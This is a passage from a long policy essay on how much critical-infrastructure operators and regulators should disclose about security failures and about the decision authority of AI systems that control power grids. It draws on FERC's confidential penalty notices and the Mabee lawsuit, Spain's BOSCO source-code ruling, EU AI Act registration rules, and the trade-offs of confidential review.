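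Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that customers pay for almost all cybersecurity spending through their bills, and so should know which companies fall short. Mabee adds that some utilities have asked to recover the fines themselves from customers. Wherever a regulator agreed, the fine would cost shareholders nothing, and customers could not easily object to a fine they had never heard of. Slocum thought the utilities mainly feared embarrassment in front of their shareholders. If that is right, publicity would put pressure on companies that a secret fine does not. However, FERC noted that when Mabee first appealed to the agency, he offered no evidence that naming companies improves compliance.

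The 2020 practice still seems to be in force, though the evidence is indirect. In October 2025 FERC staff published a report on the risks they had found in compliance with the cybersecurity standards. The report drew on non-public material, according to Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter. Customers can learn general lessons from reports like this, as the industry does, but not whether their own supplier was at fault.

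### Mabee v. FERC

Mabee had spent two decades handling freedom-of-information requests for the federal government before he began making his own to FERC. Between December 2018 and August 2019, he filed three requests to identify the companies in 253 sets of filings that NERC had made since July 2010. Some filings dealt with many companies, so the requests covered about 1,500 cases. He first asked for the full confidential notices. After FERC staff proposed a narrower request, he agreed to accept the public notices with the names added. FERC later told the court that this combination of names and details was dangerous.

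He sued in November 2019. The *Joint Status Report* (2020), which both sides filed two months later, shows that FERC had by then dealt with 22 of the 253 sets, releasing 9 names and refusing 13. FERC finished in January 2022, after more than 3,000 hours of staff time. By Mabee's count, it released 141 names, fewer than one in ten, and withheld 1,349.

FERC staff considered each case separately, asking whether the violation was technical or administrative, whether the company had since fixed it and passed an audit, and how many years had gone by. They also looked for anything in the public notice that would still help an attacker, such as an exception for old equipment or information about a supplier. These questions are sensible, but the public can't easily tell whether staff applied them consistently, because it cannot see the answers.

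Mabee cites two notices that NERC filed on the same day in July 2010. Both concerned the standard on staff training and access, and NERC reported both violations as fixed. One company paid $5,000 because it had been slow to cancel access badges in nine cases where people no longer needed them. The other paid $7,000 because four people had missed their annual security training and one had received access to a control centre before the company finished a background check.

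In 2019, FERC released the name of the company with the badge problem. In 2021, it refused to name the other company, saying the company "could become the target of a potentially bad actor". Nothing in the notices explains the difference, and the notice for the company FERC named describes the failure in more detail. The reason may be a later audit or some other confidential fact.

The legal dispute is partly about whether a name can be CEII. Mabee points out that when FERC rewrote its rules in 2016, it confirmed that a facility's name alone is not CEII. FERC replies that he wants each name attached to a description of what the owner did wrong. Mabee also argues that nothing shows FERC ever designated the names as CEII, and that any designation would have lapsed after five years. However, according to the 2019 white paper by FERC and NERC, FERC staff did designate a name as CEII when they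 decided that releasing it would help someone plan an attack. FERC also justifies withholding the names under an exemption for law-enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life.

FERC's selective releases also make it harder for the agency to rely on the exemption for CEII, which applies only where Congress left the agency no choice or set criteria for what to withhold. Mabee takes the release of 141 names as proof that FERC has been making its own choices. FERC could answer that it was applying Congress's criteria, which don't cover harmless names.

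The judge asked to read a sample of the notices in private, and FERC supplied ten in January 2024. Both sides have asked for judgment without a trial. In the latest known filing, from January 2025, Mabee submitted the two notices from 2010 as further evidence. The court had not yet ruled on either motion at that point. Winning would not by itself end the 2020 practice, because Mabee's lawsuit covers only notices filed up to 2019.

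### What evidence links naming to attacks

The 2020 reversal was based on the comments and inferences from them. Neither the passages of the second white paper that Utility Dive quoted nor FERC's later court filings identify an attack that followed the naming of a violator. Kuehnle's comparison with Colonial Pipeline supports the claim that an attack can do great harm, but he does not suggest that a published violation led the attackers there. The utilities' comments deserve some weight because utilities know their own systems best, but companies that did not want to be listed as offenders also had a reason to stress the danger.

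The only empirical evidence came from supporters of disclosure. In 2019, news reports identified Duke Energy and Pacific Gas & Electric, two of the country's largest utilities, as companies that NERC had fined. Slocum told Utility Dive that no reported spike in cyberattacks on them had followed. This is weak evidence because two companies are a small sample, attackers already knew of both, and utilities do not usually announce when someone probes their systems. Duke said only that it does not comment on such filings.

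FERC's own releases offered a better test. By 2022 it had named 141 violators whose notices were already public, and it could have compared attempted intrusions at those companies before and after it named them. Its 2024 motion contains no such comparison and mentions no harm to any of them. Even if FERC had found no increase, some doubt would remain, because it released the names it thought safest.

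Some of the evidence may be classified. Kuehnle receives secret briefings on threats to infrastructure, so he may know of attacks that the public never hears about. A judge could examine such evidence privately. His public statement relies on the court trusting his experience, and it doesn't estimate how much a name adds to what attackers could already learn.

Mabee replies that naming past violators adds almost nothing to what an attacker can already find. NERC publishes a registry of all 1,744 companies it regulates and their roles in running the grid, and he argues that an attacker would find this list more useful than the violators' names. But the registry only shows which companies are important, while the argument about the weakest target depends on knowing which are badly protected. An attacker could learn something about that from the name of a company that had a recent, serious failure.

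The age of the violations is a stronger point in Mabee's favour. By January 2025, every company in the case had reported its violation as fixed more than five years earlier, and most more than ten. FERC's concern about old devices could still justify withholding company names in notices that reveal such a device. But it is much harder to see what an attacker would gain today from the name of a company where four people missed a training course in 2009.

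The evidence therefore supports secrecy for unrepaired weaknesses and for old equipment that its owner cannot secure. It gives little support to FERC's 2020 rule, which hides even the size of a fine from the public.

### From security failures to an AI system's authority

Only some of FERC's reasoning about notices of penalty applies to descriptions of an AI's decision authority, because these describe what the AI is permitted to do, whereas a notice records a security failure. An attacker who reads that the invented grid operator's AI may cut off a tenth of the operator's customers without approval learns what controlling or deceiving the system could achieve, but learns nothing about how to get into it.

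Knowing what an attack could achieve may still affect the choice of target. If every grid operator published its AI's authority level, an attacker could pick out the systems that act alone and affect the most customers. FERC cites a 2003 ruling that let the government withhold maps of areas that a dam breach would flood, because the maps could help attackers choose a dam. However, a flood map is much more specific than an authority level, and anyone can already guess that attacking a large utility would affect more people than attacking a small one.

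Slow repairs are a weaker reason to withhold details of an AI's authority than details of equipment. An operator that regrets publishing what its AI may do can often reduce that authority, for example by requiring approval for larger disconnections, more easily than it could replace thousands of old devices. But some tasks, such as stopping a fault from spreading, leave no time for approval, so the operator may have to let some automatic system act alone regardless of what attackers know.

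An AI system's authority level is in one respect harder to publish safely than an old violation. The 2019 proposal relied on delaying disclosure until the company had fixed the problem. An authority level describes what the system may do today, so there is no repair to wait for before disclosing it. Delay would work for past events, such as an incident or a fault that an auditor found and the operator has since corrected.

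The other premises apply to AI without much change. The harm from a blackout is just as widely shared, and an operator cannot take back an authority level once it is published, just as it cannot take back a name. An attacker can also combine facts about AI, for example if one document states that a system acts alone and another gives the exact readings that trigger it.

FERC's definition of CEII is useful for sorting the facts an operator could disclose. It covers specific engineering or vulnerability information, which seems to include exact thresholds, sensor locations and an auditor's list of open faults. It doesn't seem to cover the name of the accountable director, and it probably doesn't cover a general statement that the system acts alone in a sudden shortage.

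Facts that would otherwise be public could be withheld if an operator put them in the same document as sensitive ones. Mabee found at least four notices in which NERC had combined cybersecurity violations with failures to keep trees away from power lines. FERC withheld the companies' names in these cases, although companies that break the tree rule are normally named. Similarly, an operator that described its AI's authority only in a technical file full of network diagrams could claim secrecy for the whole file. The 2019 proposal avoided this problem by putting the facts meant for the public in a separate letter.

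## The case for publishing: security should not depend on secrecy

FERC's point that nobody can withdraw a published fact also applies to a leaked one. Information can leak when employees leave, suppliers lose files or intruders copy them, so an operator that a single leak could endanger should change its system before one happens. Supporters of publication also argue that if a service can withstand an attacker who knows what its AI may do, there is little reason to keep that information from the public.

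### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea that security should not depend on secrecy comes from military codes. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a field cipher in his essay *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that it should cause no trouble if the enemy obtains the encryption method, so only the key has to stay secret. A key is a short piece of information, such as a number, that sets up the method for particular users. Kerckhoffs wanted them to be able to change it whenever they liked.

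The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that secures much of the world's internet traffic, is public in every detail, and its users keep only their keys secret. The shortest AES key has 128 binary digits, so there are 2^128 possible keys of that length, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. If one key leaks, its owner can replace it, and everyone else's messages stay safe.

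Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designers and does not require anyone to publish. An army can choose a cipher that would stay secure if the enemy captured its design, and still keep the design secret as an extra obstacle. The case for publishing also requires that the benefits of openness outweigh the loss of that obstacle. For ciphers, the main benefit is scrutiny. The US standards agency chose AES in 2000 after an open competition in which cryptographers spent years trying to break each other's designs. Whether scrutiny helps defenders more than attackers depends on the system.

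The principle suits power stations less well than ciphers, because no small, replaceable secret protects the whole plant. The owner can change passwords and access badges like keys, but can't easily change where the transformers stand or which line a region depends on. Publishing also brings the owner less help in return for the risk, because few outsiders have the equipment or experience to test a plant's control system, whereas anyone who knows the mathematics and has a computer can test a published cipher.

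Statistical models fit this principle badly for a different reason. Training spreads what a model has learned across millions or billions of numbers, so there is no small set of them that the owner could keep secret, like a key, while publishing the rest. Someone who has all the numbers can search in private for inputs that the model gets wrong. The owner can retrain the model, but that costs far more than changing a key, and the new version may make many of the same mistakes. Keeping the numbers secret is not a complete defence either, because an outsider who sees enough of a model's outputs can sometimes build a working imitation.

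Kerckhoffs's principle suggests a test for an AI system's authority level, even though that level is neither a cryptographic key nor a security flaw. The invented grid operator can assume that an attacker already knows the system is allowed to disconnect a tenth of customers without approval, and ask whether the service is still safe. If it is, the main risk of publishing is that an attacker could compare this operator with others. If it isn't, the limit is too high or the protection around the system is too weak, and keeping the limit secret fixes neither problem.

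The exact readings that trigger a disconnection are a harder case. The operator can change them, as it would a key, but only within the narrow range that keeps the grid stable, so an attacker might guess them. Keeping them secret is a poor main defence, though the operator may still have good reason to do so.

### Power over people who cannot see it

Civio, a Spanish foundation whose journalists monitor public bodies, put the democratic argument in the title of its article *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). Officials hold their powers under laws that anyone can read, so people can see the limits of a power, challenge its misuse and vote to change it. When officials hand a decision to software, the software's rules determine the outcome, and if those rules are secret, people are living under something close to a secret law.

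Spain's highest ordinary court, the Tribunal Supremo, accepted much of this reasoning in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), its ruling on a case that Civio had brought. The judges held that the reasons for an automated decision lie in the parameters that its programmers chose, and said that avoiding opaque algorithms is inherent in a democratic state. But they agreed with the government that the program was a tool, not a regulation or an official decision.

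The argument also applies to the many private companies that run critical infrastructure, though someone could object that they exercise no public power. A household can't choose a different grid, so when the invented operator decides whose supply to cut, its customers have no more say than they would over a ministry's decision. The operator also runs its network with the state's permission and under the state's rules. The argument is weaker for a system like the Swiss autopilot, which does not choose between customers.

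A better objection is that democracies keep many official decisions secret. Police don't announce whose home they will search next, and tax inspectors don't publish the exact signs that lead them to open an audit. But the law states when police may search a home and who has to authorise it, so people can know the limits of the power without knowing the details of its next use. The democratic argument therefore strongly supports publishing what an AI has authority to decide, but gives much less support to publishing technical details such as exact readings.

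### Testing a promise of human control

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

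Suppose the invented operator's government signed such an agreement, and the AI then cut power during a sudden shortage. The government could say that humans were in control because people set the AI's limits and can restore the power, while a critic could say the cuts breached the agreement. Neither could prove the other wrong until somebody had written down which decisions a person must approve in advance.

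Publishing that rule lets others check whether the operator follows it. If the operator has promised that an engineer will approve the list of districts before any lose power in a slow shortage, an employee, a court or an accident investigator can show that even one unapproved cut broke the promise. An operator that has published nothing can claim after the event that the system always had the authority it used.

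Foreign governments depend even more on published rules, because they can't summon another country's grid operator to explain itself. They would also need a common scale for human control, because the term could mean that a person must approve an AI's decision beforehand in one country, and that a person can only reverse it afterwards in another.

Publishing a rule doesn't prove that anyone follows it. Outsiders would need evidence, such as incident reports or yearly counts of autonomous actions, to detect a false description. An inspector with confidential access could also test a secret rule by comparing it with the logs, but the public would then have to trust the inspector. The independent checks in Burnham's proposal could take either form.

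### BOSCO and the electricity discount

Civio's court case concerned BOSCO, a program that decides who gets the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. The discount began in 2009 for about five million poor households, according to *Spain*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group that studies automated decisions. After a court ruling in 2016, the government tightened the rules and made everyone apply again by the end of 2018. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that anyone can study and modify, reports in *The social value of the freedom to study source code* that this resulted in close to 1.5 million approvals, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme.

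AlgorithmWatch put the number of refusals at half a million. Civio blamed the low take-up on a complicated procedure, faults in BOSCO and the lack of any explanation for refusals. These totals do not show how many people lost the discount through a software error and how many were ineligible or gave up.

To apply, a person contacts an electricity company, which enters the details of everyone in the household. BOSCO checks these details against official records and shows the company a green or red flag, or a message that it could not complete the check. The company has to follow the flag. It cannot see some of the personal data behind the result, which protects the applicant's privacy. But rejected applicants get no reasons and can only complain to the consumer authorities.

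The government's lawyers described BOSCO as merely auxiliary, and the first court to hear the case held that an official body, rather than a program, made each decision. On the scale of authority levels, however, BOSCO acts alone whenever it can complete the check, because the company must follow the flag. Spain's data protection agency similarly classed the result as an automated decision in November 2024. For years, then, the official description understated BOSCO's authority, and outsiders can find such gaps only if they can learn how a system works.

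### Seven years of refusals

In September 2018 Civio asked the Ministry for the Ecological Transition for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code and anything else that explained how it worked. The ministry did not reply, so Civio complained to Spain's Transparency Council, which hears disputes over access to public information. In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code, which it considered protected by copyright. It dismissed the ministry's claims about national and public security because the ministry had barely explained them.

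The ministry then supplied a functional analysis and a set of test cases. Civio used the design documents to show that BOSCO contained errors, which it reported to the government. It later told the courts that the program had turned down widows who qualified for the discount and had required large families to give a form of consent that the law did not call for. Civio wanted the code to look for further errors.

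By the time the case reached court, the ministry had a fuller security argument, based on two reports. In the first, the official in charge of the unit that ran BOSCO warned that an attacker could study the code for unknown flaws and exploit them before staff noticed. The official said the attacker might reach records of applicants' incomes, disabilities or experience of gender-based violence, break into other databases, commit fraud in the ministry's name or use its computers to mine cryptocurrency. In the second, the National Cryptologic Centre, a state cybersecurity body, concluded that revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities in any application more severe.

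Civio lost in December 2021 and again in April 2024, when the Audiencia Nacional, a national court, upheld the refusal. The court accepted the official's report and held that Civio had failed to disprove the danger. Civio also had to pay €3,500 in costs for the two defeats.

The Civio foundation objected in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* that the code should not contain the credentials BOSCO uses to reach other databases. This is Kerckhoffs's distinction between a method and its key. If the credentials were in the code, the ministry needed to move them whether or not it released anything. The objection addresses only part of the report, because an attacker can sometimes exploit a flaw without credentials.

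The government also weakened its own case. While it fought to keep BOSCO's code secret, it published the code of Radar Covid, its contact-tracing app, and invited the public to help improve it. The Transparency Council changed its mind and stopped opposing the release of BOSCO's code.

### What the Supreme Court required

On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo annulled the earlier decisions and ordered the government to give Civio the code. It did not reject the security reports. An appeal at this level cannot reopen questions of fact, so the judges had to accept that access to the code carried a risk and that an attacker might use a flaw to reach personal data. They could still decide whether that risk justified a refusal.

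The Cryptologic Centre had claimed that releasing code makes the flaws in any application more serious. The judges reasoned that if this danger were enough to justify refusal, courts would have to refuse every request for source code, and public security would become an absolute exception, which the legislature never intended. The lower courts had also failed to weigh the danger against the public interest in access. The judges found no reasoning behind the other exceptions the government had cited, including economic policy and the secrecy of decision-making.

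In practice, the judgment requires a Spanish public body that pleads security to do several things:

- explain the harm this particular release could cause, beyond the risk that comes with any release of the same kind
- weigh that harm against the public interest in access, on the facts of the case
- show that a refusal is justified and proportionate, bearing in mind that courts read the exceptions narrowly
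- release the rest if an exception covers only part of the information, unless what remains would be misleading or meaningless.

The judges then weighed the arguments for and against disclosure themselves. BOSCO affects people who struggle to pay for electricity, gives them no reasons for its decisions, and repeats any error automatically across many applications. No independent authority supervised such programs. The judges thought a functional description was not enough because only the code could show exactly whether BOSCO followed the law. They also found that the government had not described the risks of disclosure in enough detail, and that those risks concerned one narrowly defined operation. Their assessment of the risks is the least convincing part of their reasoning, since the lower courts had accepted that a flaw might give access to other databases.

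The judges also thought openness might improve security, because officials who expect outsiders to read their code have a reason to write it carefully, and independent readers may find flaws early. They considered this benefit just as hypothetical as the danger. They cited Radar Covid as proof that a government could publish sensitive code, but gave no evidence that publication made the app safer. More importantly, they observed that designers can usually foresee the risks of disclosure and strengthen a program in advance, which is close to what Kerckhoffs asked of a cipher.

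### What the ruling left open

The right to information still has limits. The judges wrote that transparency "may require, on occasions" access to source code, and that confidentiality, personal data and computer security should take priority when the circumstances of a case call for it. In discussing copyright, they suggested that a public body could reduce the risk of misuse by forbidding the recipient to share the code or by requiring a signed promise of limited use. The order includes no such conditions, but it only requires the government to give the code to Civio for checking, not to publish it.

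Civio and legal scholars differ on how far the ruling reaches. In its announcement, Civio wrote that the ruling now applies to any program that public bodies use and that affects citizens. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, reads it as directly affecting only BOSCO, although its reasoning may influence later cases. FSFE adds that the ruling sets a precedent only in Spain.

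Tahirí Moreno also argues that the judges were factually wrong, because nobody needs the code to check BOSCO for errors. Civio's experience partly supports this, since it had already found some errors using the design documents. But such documents describe what a program should do, and a programmer may have implemented them wrongly. Tests can reveal such mistakes only in the situations that somebody thinks to test.

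At the end of 2025, more than three months after winning the judgment, Civio was still waiting for the code, according to its management report for that year. It made enforcement a goal for 2026. The foundation's collection of case documents, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, still mentioned no handover in August 2026. It is unclear whether the government has delivered the code since. If it hasn't, nobody outside government has been able to use the ruling to find another error, and there is no evidence from this case about whether access leads to an attack.

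### Whether the reasoning reaches a grid controller

BOSCO decides who gets a discount on a bill and controls no equipment. An attacker who exploited a flaw in it might steal very sensitive data but could not black out a region. The judges relied on BOSCO's task being narrow, so the same court could weigh the interests in a grid controller's code and reach the opposite result. The reasons for access could also be weaker, because Civio wanted to compare BOSCO with a law that defines who qualifies, and many grid decisions have no comparable law.

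Supporters of publication can reply that the case concerned source code, which is among the most useful things an attacker could obtain, whereas a statement of how much authority an AI has gives no way into the system. The government lost because it relied on a general danger. A grid operator that refused even to say whether its AI acts alone would need a more specific reason than "attackers could use this".

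The line between entitlements and equipment is also less clear than the objection assumes. When the invented operator's AI picks districts to disconnect, it controls switches, but it also decides which households go without during a shortage. An error that always disconnected the same poor district first would be as unfair as BOSCO's treatment of widows, and without published rules, residents would find it as hard to prove.

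The table shows how well each of the court's main reasons applies to an AI system that controls part of a grid.

| Reason in the judgment | How far it carries over |
|---|---|
| A danger common to every release cannot justify a refusal | Fully. It depends on how a body argues, whatever its system does |
| Designers can foresee disclosure and prepare for it | Partly. It suits new systems better than old equipment that is hard to replace |
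| The program decides matters that affect vulnerable people | Where the AI chooses whose supply to cut, but hardly at all where it buys balancing energy |
| No independent authority supervises the program | Less well where an energy regulator has the power and the skills to inspect the system |
| The state wrote and owns the program, so copyright matters less | Poorly, if a private supplier owns the software |
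| The risks concern one narrow operation | Poorly, if one system can disconnect many customers |

BOSCO's code is also more informative than that of many AI systems. Tahirí Moreno notes that BOSCO does not count as AI under the European Union's AI Act. Its programmers translated written rules into instructions, which another programmer can compare with the law line by line. A trained model's code reveals much less about why the model made a particular decision, because most of its behaviour comes from numbers learned in training. The argument for releasing code is therefore weaker for such a model, but its operator can still state in a sentence what the model may do and who can stop it.

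A grid operator might well satisfy the Spanish test when it withholds its code, its sensor sites or the details of an old device that it cannot secure. It would find the test much harder to satisfy if it withheld the authority level or the name of the accountable director, because it would have to explain what new things an attacker could do with those facts. FERC's staff came closer to meeting the test when they assessed companies' names one at a time than when they made every notice secret in 2020.

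## The case for telling only regulators and vetted reviewers

Supporters of restricted disclosure want operators to tell regulators, auditors and other vetted people everything, under a duty of confidence. They argue that the public then needs to know much less. The Spanish judges gave Civio the BOSCO code partly because no independent authority supervised the program, whereas power grids usually have such an authority.

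This position fits Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires a forum that can question and judge, but not that the forum include the general public. An energy regulator can demand the invented grid operator's logs, send an inspector and impose a fine, while customers have none of these powers and few could judge whether a 0.2-second delay before a disconnection is too short.

Operators can also disclose more to readers who must keep it confidential. In a public report, they must leave out anything that might help an attacker, including facts that are harmless until someone combines them. They can show an inspector the exact thresholds, sensor locations and unfixed faults, so even the facts most dangerous to publish get some scrutiny.

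Oversight requires the power to act on information as well as access to it. A researcher who reads CEII under a confidentiality agreement, for example, cannot penalise a power company for its failings. Restricted disclosure also creates a risk, because a regulator that holds details of the weak points of every grid operator in a country is a more attractive target than any single operator.

### Open, closed and national registers in the EU AI Act

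The European Union's AI Act uses restricted disclosure for some high-risk systems and public disclosure for others. The Act allows high-risk systems but sets extra requirements for their providers, usually the companies that developed them. Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas.

Under Article 49, providers register most of these systems in an EU database before selling them or putting them into service, and public bodies register their use of them. Police, migration and border systems go into a closed section of the database. Safety systems for critical infrastructure go only into national registers. The table follows the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 49* and the list of required facts in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*.

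| Route | Systems | Facts required | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open part of the EU database | Most listed uses, such as ranking emergency calls | Provider, product name, purpose, data used and operating logic in brief, status, any certificate, countries, declaration of conformity, instructions for use. Public bodies add their name and summaries of their impact assessments | Anyone |
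| Open part, short entry | Systems in a listed use that the provider considers exempt because they pose little risk | Provider, product name, purpose, ground for the exemption, status | Anyone |
| Closed section | Police, migration and border systems | Provider, product name, purpose, status, countries. Public bodies add their name | The Commission and certain national authorities |
| National register | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | None listed in Annex VIII | Article 49 does not specify |

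Article 71 provides for the database, which the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe as publicly available except for systems in certain security-relevant areas.

Officials get less information from the closed section than the public gets from the open one. Closed entries leave out the operating logic and the instructions for use, so an authority has to request them. Neither section has a separate field for the system's level of authority or for the override. A provider might describe both in the instructions for use, but Annex VIII does not require a plain statement of who can approve, stop or reverse the system's decisions.

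Article 49 keeps high-risk infrastructure systems out of the EU database, but it makes no such exception for systems that the provider considers exempt. Read literally, it would put a harmless grid tool in a public database and a dangerous one in a national register that may be closed. This may seldom happen. The law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to have little practical relevance to infrastructure (*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026).

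Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that lawmakers kept the duty to register exempt systems when they amended the Act in 2026, but simplified it. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons for claiming an exemption, so a reader can see which legal ground a provider relied on but not why the provider thought it applied.

### Ireland's register

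In 2026 the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, passed an Act that requires a new AI Office to keep a national register of high-risk infrastructure systems, serious incidents and prohibited uses of AI. The Office must keep the register in a "secure and accessible format", but the section that creates it does not specify who may have access. Matheson's *Irish Government Publishes Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) predicted that the register would support "transparency and coordination" in supervision, which could describe a public website or a file that regulators share.

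The government's first outline of the law was broader. It would have put every high-risk system listed in Annex III on the register, according to ByrneWallace Shields' *Publication of the General Scheme on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill*. It is unclear whether any member state has promised to make its register of infrastructure systems public.

Ireland does meet the condition that the forum be competent. Lynch and Davis (2026), in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for members of parliament, explain that the country relies on its existing regulators, coordinated by a central office. According to LexBlog, the government's outline assigns supervision of high-risk AI in water, gas, heating and electricity to the utilities regulator. Its staff already know how a grid works, which the staff of a general AI regulator might not.

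### Which electricity and water systems count

Registration depends on whether a system is a "safety component", a term lawmakers redefined in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the term to components intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and to components whose failure would endanger people or property.

Two new paragraphs in Article 6 set the boundary. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of things like efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b brings back any whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. For example, a program that only picks the cheapest power stations would normally fall outside the definition, but it would be covered if a wrong choice could endanger people.

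The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published that May, take a narrow view. A safety component in infrastructure must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and a system used only for cybersecurity does not qualify. The draft gives these examples for electricity and water:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
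|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Cameras, radar and drone control that guard a site; detection of anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Demand forecasts; forecasts of grid imbalance; warnings of a coming outage; cybersecurity monitoring; checks on photographs of installed meters |
| Water | A pressure sensor that uses AI; prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |

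The Commission's draft treats detecting an anomaly as high-risk but not warning of an outage, and the reason for the difference is hard to see. The Commission reasons that the warning is one precaution among several, that the grid can run safely without it, and that staff decide what to do. It concedes that a bad imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but excludes these forecasts because the link to any harm is indirect. Lawmakers adopted paragraph 1b after the draft came out, and a regulator could reasonably read that paragraph as covering some of these forecasts.

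The European Commission looks at a system's purpose when deciding whether it is high-risk, and requiring human approval does not exempt it. This stops providers from evading the rules simply by involving a person, but it also means that the "high-risk" label does not show whether a system only advises or acts alone.

The draft also requires that a member state has identified the company using the system as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law on resilience. The company need not tell its AI suppliers that it has this status. If an outsider searched an open national register and found no entry for a water company, they could not tell whether the company used no AI, used AI that was not a safety component, or was not a critical entity.

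### The invented grid operator under these rules

The invented operator's system would probably count as a safety component, since it disconnects customers in a sudden shortage to save the rest of the grid. The operator could object that its conventional relays would do the same job if the AI failed, since the Commission wants backup systems taken into account. But the relays help only when the AI fails to act, and cannot stop it from mistakenly cutting power to a home where someone depends on medical equipment. Paragraph 1b covers such malfunctions.

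With two million customers, the operator may well be a critical entity. If it is, the system belongs in the national register, whatever the duty engineer's role. The entry might include the 10% limit on disconnections without approval or only the product's name, depending on what the country requires.

The operator may never have to register the system. The 2026 regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement does not expressly cover the registration duty in Article 49, but it covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so providers have little to register before then. A system already in service on that date stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private operators have no such deadline.

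This leaves a gap where customers have most at stake. The invented system only advised in its first year, and the operator later let it act alone. If the operator did that by changing a permission setting, it could argue that the design had stayed the same and that the largest increase in the system's authority therefore did not have to be registered. The supplier could also keep selling the same model to other operators on the old terms after 2027, as long as it did not change the design.

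The energy regulator might still learn about the system through its ordinary powers over grid companies, but customers would have to trust that the regulator had asked.

### Verdicts and totals from confidential records

Outsiders can check some of what happens in a closed review without reading the confidential material. The most familiar method is an audit with a public verdict. An auditor reads the operator's logs in confidence, then publishes a short statement of the period covered, the records examined and whether the system ever exceeded its authority. The auditor can give the list of open faults to the operator privately. Even the number of faults might point attackers to a weak company, so the auditor could withhold it until the repair deadline has passed.

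An audit is less trustworthy if the operator can dismiss the auditor, because the operator then has some control over the result. The regulator should therefore appoint the auditor, even if the operator pays.

Legislators can do similar work in closed session, with the advantage that voters can remove them. The US Senate's intelligence committee investigated in secret the CIA's detention of terrorism suspects. In 2014 it published a highly critical summary of about 500 pages, while the full report of more than 6,000 pages remained classified. But few legislators know much about grid control, so a committee would probably be better at questioning the regulator than at inspecting the software.

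The Irish Act supports that kind of questioning by requiring the head of the AI Office to answer to parliamentary committees. If the head and a committee disagree about whether the law excuses the head from answering, either can take the dispute to the High Court.

Aggregate statistics can conceal unfairness because they give totals instead of a log of events. All six disconnections that the invented system made on its own last year might have hit the same district. To address this, the regulator could also publish the share of disconnected homes that were in the poorest fifth of districts. A figure of 60%, for example, would alert customers to a problem without revealing where any switch is. Someone with access to the logs would still have to check the totals.

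Delayed release suits reports on past incidents, but the delay needs a fixed end date, which CEII protection lacks in practice. If a report can be published only after a fault is repaired, an operator can keep it secret by not repairing the fault.

### Proving later that a document has not changed

A cryptographic commitment lets an operator keep a document secret now and prove later that nobody has altered it. It uses a hash function, a public calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, often called a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the text produces a different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its fingerprint other than guessing the text and checking.

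Suppose the invented operator wants to keep its disconnection limit secret. On 1 March its document, *m*, contains one sentence: "The system may disconnect at most 10% of customers without approval." The operator picks a long random number, *r*, and publishes only the fingerprint *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is the hash function.

In November the system disconnects 15% of customers, and the operator tells investigators that 15% was always the limit. The investigators ask for the document and the random number and repeat the calculation. A document with a 15% limit does not produce the March fingerprint with any random number, so the operator cannot support its claim. If it hands over the original, the fingerprints match and the investigators learn the real limit.

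Without the random number, an outsider could discover the secret by writing the sentence with every whole percentage from 1 to 100, calculating the 100 fingerprints and seeing which one matched. The operator might also try to prepare two documents with the same fingerprint and reveal whichever suited it. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, that would take about 2^128 attempts, which is the number of possible 128-bit AES keys.

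A commitment proves that the document existed in that form when the operator published the fingerprint, but not that the software followed it. An operator could also publish fingerprints of several versions and later reveal the most convenient one, or claim to have lost the file. A regulator can prevent both by accepting only one fingerprint per system at a time and keeping its own copy of the document and the random number.

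### Weak, captured or silent regulators

Restricted disclosure depends on the reviewer doing its job, and critics doubt that it will. A regulator may come to serve the industry it supervises, a problem known as capture. Its staff talk to utilities every week but rarely to customers. They rely on the companies for information, and some hope to work for them later. Secrecy makes capture harder to detect, because nobody else can compare the regulator's conclusions with the evidence.

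In the United States, staff at FERC and NERC planned to publish the names of companies that broke cybersecurity rules, then dropped the plan. They may have given in to pressure from the utilities or heard a good argument. The public cannot easily judge which, because it can no longer see the records that would help.

Regulators also lack people and time. The European Union said it postponed the high-risk rules partly because national authorities were set up late. In Germany, Sombetzki (2026) told the federal parliament that a planned chamber to oversee the state's own use of high-risk AI, in areas such as policing and border control, needed stronger guarantees of independence and expertise. The chamber would review the kind of system that the EU lists in the closed section of its database, though it would not supervise power companies. The public cannot see that section, so it cannot make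 up for a weak supervisor.

A regulator can also keep much of its work confidential. The Irish AI Office must publish an annual report, but it largely decides what to include unless the minister gives directions. It can also declare whole classes of information confidential, and staff who disclose confidential information without permission commit a crime. The Act exempts whistleblowers protected by Irish law.

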